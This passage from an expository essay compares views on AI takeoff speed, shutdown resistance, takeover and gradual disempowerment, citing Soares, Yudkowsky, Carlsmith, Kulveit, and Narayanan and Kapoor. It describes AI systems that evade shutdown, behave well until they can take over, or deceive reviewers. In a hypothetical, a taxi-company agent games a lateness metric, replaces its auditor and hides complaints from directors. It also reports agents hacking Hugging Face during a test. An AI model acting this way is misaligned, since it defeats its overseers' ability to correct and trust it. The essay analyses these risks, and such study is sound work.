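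Soares thinks that ability spreads more readily than good behaviour because nearly every task rewards accurate reasoning and good planning. A system that learns these skills in one field can use them in another. But accurate reasoning is equally useful for almost any goal, so it doesn't push a system towards the goal its makers had in mind. It may even push the system away from that goal, because a system that plans well will notice that it can't achieve much after people switch it off, and so will have a reason to get round whatever training made it accept this.

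Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations. They follow instructions, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more general, and the training that made it a better reasoner keeps working, but the training that made it accept shutdown doesn't. He stresses that this doesn't require a system to rewrite itself, because humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

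The analogy with evolution is weaker than it first looks, because developers can, if imperfectly, explain their aim to an AI system, check whether it has understood and change course when they see a problem. Evolution could do none of this, and Soares acknowledges that the difference gives developers a better chance. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes also sets out the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than ability does. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who picture an AI system working under close human correction tend to be more hopeful than those who picture it learning and acting on its own. Byrnes himself ends up mostly pessimistic.

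Evidence about this is hard to get. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects systems to give them before a sharp turn anyway. He admitted that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may see nothing to change their minds until it is too late. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his own mind, as could systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn. But he couldn't specify the thresholds, and hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

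### Only one chance

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a Before, when no AI system can take over and people can learn from their mistakes, and an After, when some system can take over. Developers have to learn their safety methods in the first period, and the methods have to work the first time they are used in the second. According to a passage in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any lesson from the earlier systems depends on an untested theory of how AI minds change between the two periods. If the theory is wrong, there may be no one left to correct it.

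*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) illustrates this with space probes. NASA's Mars Observer flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had a vacuum chamber, experience with earlier probes and excellent knowledge of physics, but it had never flown this probe on this journey.

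A way of fixing mistakes can also fail. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update for its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates. If a Waymo update goes wrong, the company can still send a technician to the car.

Unlike a space probe, an AI system might also behave well only while it waits for a chance to do harm. Yudkowsky says you can't find out whether someone is safe with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a patient thief would return the ten. A long clean record would therefore be much weaker evidence about such a system than about a robotaxi.

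The argument only requires a takeover to happen faster than people can respond. Yudkowsky compares it to the fall of France in 1940. German troops took days to come through the Ardennes forest, where the French had left a gap in their fortifications, but France couldn't rebuild its defences in days. The argument also doesn't say that alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he wasn't claiming that any of the difficulties he listed would defeat human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

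### How much can people learn beforehand?

Having only one chance isn't always alarming. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, because if the water is poisoned you can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time by practising on similar but less dangerous problems, as with the Moon landing. Having only one chance with general AI is therefore alarming only if practice on weaker systems can't teach people enough.

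Christiano and the AI researcher Sam Marks, both quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, think people can learn a lot from weak AI systems. Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to show which methods work. Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Defenders of the essay answer that Yudkowsky never denied that people could learn something, but doubts they will learn enough. Another commenter replied that this is a matter of degree, and that the essay's historical examples can't show how well lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. That seems right, because Mars Observer shows that careful people can fail but gives little evidence of how often they do.

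A commenter also asked whether an AI system that tries to take over faces the same problem. It would be attempting something new, against opponents it had never fought, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. The system could wait until it was more confident, but people might replace it in the meantime, so some systems might try too early. A failed attempt helps only if people respond to it, and another commenter doubted that it would lead to lasting prevention.

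Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a first critical try. He defines a decisive advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four ways AI agents (systems that pursue goals through many steps they choose themselves) could have one.

| Kind of advantage | What would be true | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | A single agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one agent |
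| Agents in coordination | A group could take over together and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them coordinating |
| Separate agents, within a short time | Enough agents grabbing power at about the same time would leave people powerless, even without a plan | Very hard, because stopping coordination isn't enough |
| Separate agents, over a long time | The same would happen even if the attempts were spread out | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

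Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let a single agent reach this position, and he thinks they might succeed. He is less hopeful about keeping groups of agents from reaching it. If it takes one powerful AI to defend against another, the defenders and attackers together may hold enough power to take over. They wouldn't need to agree on anything in advance, since a war could make it easier for many agents at once to seize power, or one agent's attempt could prompt others to join in. This would be a correlated failure, like a fleet of robotaxis stopping in a blackout, but far more serious.

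Reviews of the book in 2025 questioned other parts of the argument. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier wrote that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell a story that its authors' circle developed mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI's values warp beyond recognition during "FOOM", an explosive burst of self-improvement. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the reviewer was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's. The book's title drops that condition, and the reviewer doubted the extra steps needed to justify the broader claim. Techniques may improve before anyone builds such a system, possibly with the help of weaker AI.

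The philosopher William MacAskill, who also criticised the book, took part in the exchange in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His critic had read him as saying that everything would be fine as long as AI's ability kept to its existing trend. MacAskill denied this and said he favoured trying many different safeguards. He also objected when the critic defended the book by citing a double-digit chance of ruin, because the book argues that ruin is much closer to certain. A steady trend could make tests on weaker systems more informative and still leave a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

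### Which premises need a jump in ability

If general intelligence is a single discovery, ability should jump, or at least rise very steeply, once somebody makes it. The strong claim that nobody will see dangerous abilities coming also depends on a jump or very steep rise. A takeover by one agent acting alone is much more likely after a jump, because its rivals and the world's defences would be far behind. However, a fast enough trend could give one company a similar lead.

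Other premises don't depend on a sudden jump. General ability could broaden year by year and still become broad enough to be dangerous. Soares's claim that ability carries over further than good behaviour could come true over five years as easily as over five days, although developers would have much longer to notice and respond if it took years.

The one-chance argument also holds if ability rises smoothly. Some system or group of systems will still be the first that could take over, unless people prevent any from reaching that position. With smooth progress, the last system that people can safely test will be very similar in ability to the first that they can't, but the two may still behave differently because the tested system never had a real opportunity to take over.

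## The view that progress is gradual but the danger changes in kind

Christiano expects weak general systems to change the world long before strong ones exist, but he doesn't think this makes the strong ones safe. Joe Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit hold the related view that AI could become dangerous in ways that a driverless car isn't, even if each system is only slightly better than the one before it.

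### How fast a slow takeoff would be

In 2018, Christiano described a gradual takeoff, which he called "slow", as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. AI Impacts quotes the test as also requiring an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, and the world economy has never grown fast enough to double in four.

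The word "slow" is therefore misleading. Bostrom had defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate. He expected AI that was merely very powerful to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, and thought AI powerful enough to bring 100% would probably follow within years, not decades.

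*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten article, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson with a similar result. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this continuous but fast change to skiing down Mount Everest. A government elected at the start of those three years might still be in office at the end.

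Economic statistics might not give much warning either. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but have little effect on total output until it was almost able to transform the economy. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and quadruples its production every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output would grow by about 6% in the first year and 113% in the fourth. This economy could fail Christiano's test even though AI production had grown at a constant rate.

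### What a general worker could do that a car can't

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith sets three conditions for the kind of system that worries him. It has advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It plans, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. And it has strategic awareness, meaning its model includes what it could gain from power over people. A self-driving car plans in a limited way, but its model of the road doesn't include what it could gain by controlling the company that owns it. A system could meet all three conditions without being able to do every human job, and AI could reach them by small steps. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) makes a related case by comparing AGI to a second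 species, more intelligent than our own.

A general AI worker can also take a wider range of actions than a driving system. Engineers can list what a car does with its wheels and brakes, and then test it. An agent with a computer and a bank account can write programs, sign contracts and send messages to anyone, so it can cause harm that nobody thought to test for. Driving safety can also be measured per mile, but the agent's work has no obvious equivalent unit. A long record of safe office work is therefore weaker evidence of future behavior than a similar driving record.

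A general worker is also useful because it gets around obstacles. A self-driving car that meets a closed road takes another road or stops, while an agent that finds a file locked or a payment refused may look for another way to finish the job. That is helpful when the obstacle is a broken printer, but the obstacle may be a safeguard. An agent that is better at solving problems will also be better at getting past safeguards, unless its makers have trained it to respect them.

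An agent may solve some problems by involving other people. A car mostly needs others to keep out of its way, but an agent can persuade them, pay them, mislead them or give instructions to other AI systems. Taking away an agent's permission to do something therefore gives less protection, because the agent may get someone who still has permission to do it instead. A company could bar an agent from transferring money and still lose the money if the agent sent the finance department a convincing invoice.

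An AI agent can be copied faster than a robotaxi fleet can grow, which changes the scale of the danger. Waymo needs another car for every additional driver, which takes time and gives regulators something to count. Another copy of an agent needs only more computing power. This costs money, but a company with spare chips could start thousands of copies in an afternoon. The copies might all make the same mistake, as robotaxis can, but a robotaxi fleet has only a few thousand vehicles, which limits the damage. If someone stole a copy, the company could not recall it as Waymo recalls its software.

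The most important difference is that a general system could replace the people who deal with failures. When a Waymo gets stuck, remote staff, police officers and regulators can help because they can do things the car can't. A general system could take over the jobs of the remote staff and of the investigators who check its mistakes, so the same fault could affect both the work and the inspection. After some years, fewer people might have the skills to take the work back. Capable people can contain many of the other dangers while they remain in charge, but if AI has replaced them, mistakes that used to be recoverable might no longer be.

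None of these properties is wholly new. Computer worms copy themselves, but they can't argue with the person trying to remove them. Trading programs move money, but they can't take over the regulator's job. The gradual view is that the danger changes as systems combine these properties. This change could take years and still leave people facing something they had never dealt with.

### The same bad goal in a car and a company

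Suppose a taxi company wants a punctual service and tells its AI to minimise the number of trips recorded as late. The goal is badly specified because a trip can be recorded as on time and still be useless to the passenger.

A self-driving car with this goal might brake too hard, or drop passengers off two streets early to end the trip on time, and someone could get hurt. But passengers would complain, and engineers would find the early stops in the log. The company could then send every car a new goal that night, and the cars would have no way to interfere.

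A general agent running the whole company would have more options. It could buy better cars, as the directors wanted, but it could also quote longer journey times, refuse trips to distant suburbs and start the clock later. If it were more capable still, it might replace the auditor who counted late trips with one who accepted its definition of lateness. Suppose it then learned that the directors were about to give it a better goal. It would predict that recorded lateness would rise after the change, so even without disliking anyone, it would have a reason to keep the complaints away from the directors or delay their meeting.

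An agent able to run a company would presumably understand that the directors wanted punctual taxis. The danger is that it might not act on that understanding. Gradual progress helps because an early agent's tricks would be clumsy and the directors would catch many of them. But if the directors then trained the agent only against the tricks they caught, they might end up with one that preferred subtler tricks.

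### How a smooth rise can have an abrupt effect

The directors' protection depends on being able to check the agent's work, and they could lose that ability quickly without any jump in AI. Another illustration shows how. Suppose that agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that human reviewers can reliably check tasks of up to 16 hours. If the length that agents can manage doubles every four months, it reaches the reviewers' limit after four doublings:

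months until they meet = 4 × log₂(16 ÷ 1) = 16

| Month | Longest task agents complete | Compared with what reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 6% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 13% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 25% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 100% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 200% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 400% |

For the first year, reviewers can check everything, and they might reasonably conclude that supervision works. Then, with no change in the growth rate, the agents go from half of what reviewers can check in month 12 to twice as much in month 20. They reach the reviewers' limit in month 16, so if the company needs a year to change how it supervises agents, it has to start in month 4, when they can only do two-hour tasks.

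The calculation assumes that reviewers don't improve. If better tools doubled the length of task reviewers could check every year, agents would catch up with them after 24 months instead of 16. If reviewers improved as fast as agents, agents would never catch up. Supervision also has no sharp limit, because people can check samples, and many results are easier to check than to produce. The real change would therefore be less clear-cut than in the table. However, the tools that help reviewers may themselves be AI, in which case people also need a way to check the tools.

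In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit distinguishes a true cliff from a slope so steep that it looks like a cliff from a distance. A slope includes intermediate systems, and like Marks, he thinks developers could learn from those that are still bad at deception. He imagines a company that tests a model for deception throughout training and stops training when the results begin to get worse. But he adds that "continuity does not imply safety", because people could align individual systems and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

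One commenter asked whether a slope would help if an AI system went from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit thought it could, because developers with a fast enough warning system could stop training. He also expected that a system able to learn so fast would have had noticeable predecessors. Another commenter objected that the system might pretend to have stopped improving. A third suggested that whether the change is a jump or a slope matters less than whether it is too fast for people to respond.

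That last suggestion seems right, and it means the same progress can be gradual for one institution and abrupt for another. An automated test can stop a training run within minutes, but a company may need weeks to change its rules and a parliament may need years to pass a law.

Speed also affects who gains power. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one group could become decisively stronger than everyone else even if progress were continuous. Faster progress can turn a short lead in time into a large technological advantage. For example, if AI made military technology advance 30 times as fast as it does today, a state that was one year ahead would have weapons that would take its rivals 30 years to develop at today's pace.

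The figure of 30 is only an illustration, and the leader might not be able to use its whole advantage. It would have to turn designs into working weapons, which takes factories and time. Rivals could steal its methods or hire its staff, and some already have nuclear weapons. Still, Kokotajlo is right that competition can be dangerous even without a sudden breakthrough, because if everyone is progressing fast enough, a rival six months behind may be too far behind.

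### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose power without any group seizing it or any AI system disobeying an order. In their account, institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on their ideas. If AI can do all of this better or more cheaply, organisations that use AI will outcompete those that rely on people, and will have less reason to care what people want.

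Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how the process would unfold. AI would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated content would increasingly determine which ideas spread. Governments could become efficient bureaucracies run by AI, in which citizens have no real role.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines an extreme version. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon produce and buy most of the world's output, so share prices can rise while most people get poorer. Eventually humans are a minority of voters. The scenario depends on governments giving robots legal rights and votes, which they could refuse, but the economic part needs fewer assumptions.

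People can rely on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. They might still be numerous and well off. A city depends on its water company, for instance, but it isn't disempowered while the council can replace the managers. By this standard, the moment when people can no longer reverse their reliance on AI matters more than the moment when AI does most of the work, and it may be much harder to notice.

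In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people often answer the argument by moving the problem to another institution. If he says that workers will lose economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says that the state will no longer need its citizens, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it. Each reply is reasonable on its own. But if institutions serve people because they depend on them, AI could weaken the economy, the state and the culture at once, and we couldn't rely on any of them to make up for the failure of the others.

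### Would ownership, votes or law be enough?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the argument holds if developers can make AI systems do what their owners intend at little extra cost. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, and they could ask their AI systems which arrangements would make them lose it, then avoid those. He is more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else. A commenter who shared some of his doubts noted that shareholders today often have little idea what their companies are doing, yet still receive most of the benefit.

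One of the paper's authors replied that people might see the danger and still be unable to avoid it, because a company that let its directors deliberate for a week would lose business to one whose AI decided in seconds. Others questioned how much control powerful people have, since prime ministers and chief executives often have to serve the institutions they lead. They also expected the most capable AI systems to be loyal to the companies and governments that built them rather than to individual citizens.

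These replies explain how most people could lose influence, but they are less convincing about the owners. It is hard to see why rich people with obedient and very capable advisers would all fail to protect themselves. Greenblatt's objection therefore makes it less likely that everyone will be disempowered, but it offers little reassurance to people who live on wages and own no shares.

Such a person might rely on voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But votes matter only if governments respect them. In the comments on Kulveit's essay, one reader recalled that Belarusians protested after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election with no apparent effect on their rulers, and attributed this to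 a lack of bargaining power.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the future to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on public services and jobs but give their citizens little say in who governs them. The comparison suggests instead that people may be comfortable and still have little power. Even this isn't inevitable, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. However, Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needed its citizens to work.

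Modern societies also support many people who do no paid work, including children and the retired. A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked why institutions hadn't already abandoned them. Another replied that their relatives include people whom institutions need. A pensioner's daughter may be a nurse, a voter and a taxpayer, and she would object if the state stopped her mother's pension. If AI replaced the daughter at work, neither woman would have that protection.

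Law might protect people even if they had no economic value left. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers this objection with a model of bargaining between people and an AI system that gradually stops needing them. Once the system no longer depends on people, it gains nothing from trading with them. The paper compares this to *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion, a part most complex cells need, after it acquired another way to perform the essential functions.

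In the model, δ is what people lose if bargaining fails. If the AI system can get everything it wants without touching what people have, δ is zero and they are no worse off than before AI. But δ is above zero if the system wants the land, energy or materials that people hold, so economic growth alone doesn't guarantee their safety. According to the paper, laws would protect people if the laws still bound AI after people had lost their bargaining power. But someone would have to enforce them, and by then the police and the courts might depend on AI.

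Jedlička doubts that people would wait quietly for this to happen. He objects that accounts such as Kulveit's include feedback that speeds up the loss of power but none that slows it, and that they describe a society with no serious opposition. He expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, perhaps before it can do it, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Their reaction could slow or reverse the spread of AI. It could also cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", even if technical progress is smooth.

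This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. But strikes and tax revolts work because employers need the workers and governments need the money, so resistance is likely to be most effective while AI still depends on people. For a similar reason, *Position* urges governments to tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

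## The view that general AI continues ordinary automation

Taxing AI early makes sense if people are likely to lose their economic value. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that this will happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most people's lives. They also expect people to stay in charge of AI, and they worry most about familiar harms such as inequality, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power.

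A "normal" technology can still have large effects and keep improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone won over by the disappointment may have misunderstood them. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they don't think sudden upheaval or loss of control follows from that.

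Their thesis combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool they can control. Someone could accept the recommendation but doubt the prediction. They present the prediction as the median outcome and leave out military AI.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder. With each rung, getting a computer to do a new task takes less effort, so the same effort covers more tasks. Suppose a shop wants a computer to sort complaints by department. With an ordinary programming language, someone has to write rules for each kind of complaint. With machine learning, which finds patterns in examples, someone only has to collect complaints that staff have already sorted. With a large language model, a sentence of instructions may be enough.

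AGI may not be the top rung, where the effort falls to nothing. People have thought they were near the top before. In 1956, after the first programmable computers, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards human-like AI in two months. The one rung that seems to remain may also turn out to be several. Language models can already learn from a handful of examples, as people do, but only for a limited range of tasks.

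The ladder is a useful alternative to Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans because it includes many earlier gains in generality that didn't end in disaster. But it doesn't show that every step is equally large. A step that lets a system work unsupervised for a month could matter far more for safety than one that made translation software easier to write.

### Why the effects could take decades

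A better AI model changes the economy only after someone builds products with it and organisations learn to use them. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric ones gained little at first. They gained much more when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant training and hiring workers differently. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Narayanan thinks AI will need a similar reorganisation of work, and that this change has hardly begun, even among programmers.

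One reply is that software agents don't need new vehicles, roads or factories. They can use a firm's existing programs, and a capable agent could help redesign the firm's work around itself, which an electric motor could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making software available doesn't mean people will use it, because they have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. Much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one, and some organisations will refuse to share their data. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

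These delays are real, but agents avoid some others that slowed electricity. The 40-year figure is therefore evidence that adoption can take much longer than invention, but it is a poor guide to how long the adoption of agents will take.

### Costly mistakes and the march of nines

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of how safety slows adoption. They compare the cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, a better system produced better experience to learn from, which led to a still better system. AlphaZero repeated this cycle fast enough to surpass all human players within hours. Self-driving took more than two decades because a car's mistakes on public roads can hurt people, so companies could expand testing only a little at a time.

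In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla for about five years, calls the same problem a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work again. He thinks software agents face the same problem, and that their mistakes could be even worse than a car's. He expects AGI to leave annual economic growth at roughly the 2% of the past two and a half centuries.

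The march of nines can also have abrupt effects. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing the job is p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability of each step | Total effort, if each nine costs the same | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 90% |
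| 99.99% | 4 | 99% |

With one nine of reliability (90%), the agent is useless for this job. With three (99.9%), it is good enough for many employers, although each nine took the same effort. The time this takes also depends on how much developers spend, so a company that doubles its spending may reach the next nine sooner. Karpathy's comparison is good evidence that an impressive demonstration can come long before a dependable product, but it doesn't show that the last gains in reliability will feel gradual to the people whose jobs are at stake.

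Narayanan's team has tried to measure reliability separately from ability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those. Or the agent might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. The tests his team examined would give both agents the same score. The team also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they know when they have failed, and whether people can undo the damage. Across models released by three leading companies over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

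Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working without human help. A robotaxi does high-stakes work by itself but isn't general-purpose. A general-purpose agent can draft a legal filing, but a lawyer has to check it. He hopes reliability will keep improving. If it does, an agent could eventually have all three properties, and this reason for keeping the lawyer would disappear.

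### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

Slow adoption gives less protection against people who want to cause harm. A hospital may spend years deciding how to use an AI system, while a criminal can use the same system to attack the hospital right away. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational change. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities made it an abnormal danger.

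They answer that misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Defenders adopted these tools too, and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Similarly, someone who gets advice from AI on making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for them. But they admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a time in the early days of the internet, and they think many schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

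The companies that build AI don't have to wait for adoption either. They can use their most capable systems internally before selling them, and their staff are probably the world's most expert and willing users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most benefits and risks come from deployment, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less. But a laboratory that gives an agent tools and a long task has already deployed it as far as safety is concerned.

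This worry became more than theoretical in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they presented as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which had largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Whichever diagnosis is right, the harm occurred without customers first having to reorganise their factories.

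### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI alone should be compared with people using AI. If AI improves, those people become more capable too.

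Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as two steps, in which a very able system first gains a great deal of power and then uses it against people's wishes. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by giving a system access only to what its job requires, making its actions reversible, watching for unusual behaviour and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. In the imaginary taxi company that wanted fewer late trips, the agent might still quote misleading journey times, but it couldn't replace the auditor because nobody would have given it that authority.

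Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to notice an AI system's bad goals before giving it much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to stories in which an AI system takes an instruction too literally, but it is less convincing about a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to pursue other goals. They regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use better AI to detect deception, even if better AI can also deceive. That may be true, but it makes safety depend partly on detection keeping up with deception.

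AI agents can also gain power that nobody gave them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they entered systems without authorisation. Limiting permissions is still worthwhile, but an agent that is skilled enough at hacking can get around the limits.

### Would competitors hand over power too early?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can push firms to remove human checks. They say that a firm that requires human approval for every action usually ends up with people approving without thinking, or loses business to a less careful firm, so they prefer monitoring and audits. They also expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to make firms pay for harm to others. Competition once made American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants more dangerous, and regulation reversed this.

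Robotaxis are their recent example. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, which is plausible, but the example covers only three companies in one industry. Cars are also an unusually easy case, because crashes are visible and people can tell whose car was involved.

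Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's software caused a particular harm. Competition there seems to have weakened safety, and regulators have been slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An office agent that gives slightly self-serving advice to thousands of managers would be more like social media.

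Narayanan thinks companies run entirely by AI would be dystopian even if the AI did what it was supposed to, because they would harm human dignity and democracy. He says that preventing them will take hard work, policy and politics. This is a reasonable goal, but it means that people have to fight for human control, which the history of electricity can't guarantee.

### Why there may be no moment to watch for

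Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI lacks two features of the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its military effects were immediate. Definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, but people care about AGI because of its expected effects, which depend on how people use it. A system that can browse the web and run programs could become superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program. It might meet some definitions of AGI and still fail at many ordinary jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it has no consequences for business or safety.

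Greg Brockman's announcement about Astra, which left users to decide whether it was AGI, supports part of this. Narayanan is willing to say that AGI is already here in one sense. He thinks current models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as firms solve the problems of using them.

Particular dangers may still have thresholds even if AGI has none. An agent may become able to hide its mistakes from its reviewers, or to break into a well-defended network, whether or not it can do ordinary office work such as payroll. If it is hard to tell when an agent gains these abilities, that is a reason to put safeguards in place earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems and mandatory incident reporting, which would help with some of these dangers but not with a failure that people cannot recover from.

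### New work for people

When machines take over a task, it becomes cheaper and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that if AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work, what counts as AGI keeps changing, because automation changes which work is valuable. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Factory work has similarly changed from making things by hand to monitoring the machines that make them.

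Jobs also include more than their most obvious task. A truck driver inspects the vehicle, protects the cargo, deals with paperwork and talks to customers, and self-driving software does none of this. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. AI may even increase this work by making new projects cheaper to start.

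This argument is weaker if a machine can learn the new tasks too. Electric motors created jobs for electricians that the motors could not do. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more general, because automating each new task takes less time. If people need two years to train for a new occupation and AI needs two weeks, most of them will finish training after the work has been automated.

Narayanan answers that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. Creativity and good judgement about what is worth doing are much harder to test, so he expects them to remain human for longer. He admits that people might eventually lose this race, but thinks it far too early to give up. His answer is plausible for the next few years. In the longer run, supervision will remain a human job only if people can still supervise, or insist on doing it when AI would be cheaper.

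### Has automation sped up?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Automation* that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so an approaching revolution in automation should leave some trace in recent data. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for such a trace in 1,505 expert reports of how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tested what best predicted the reported levels of automation.

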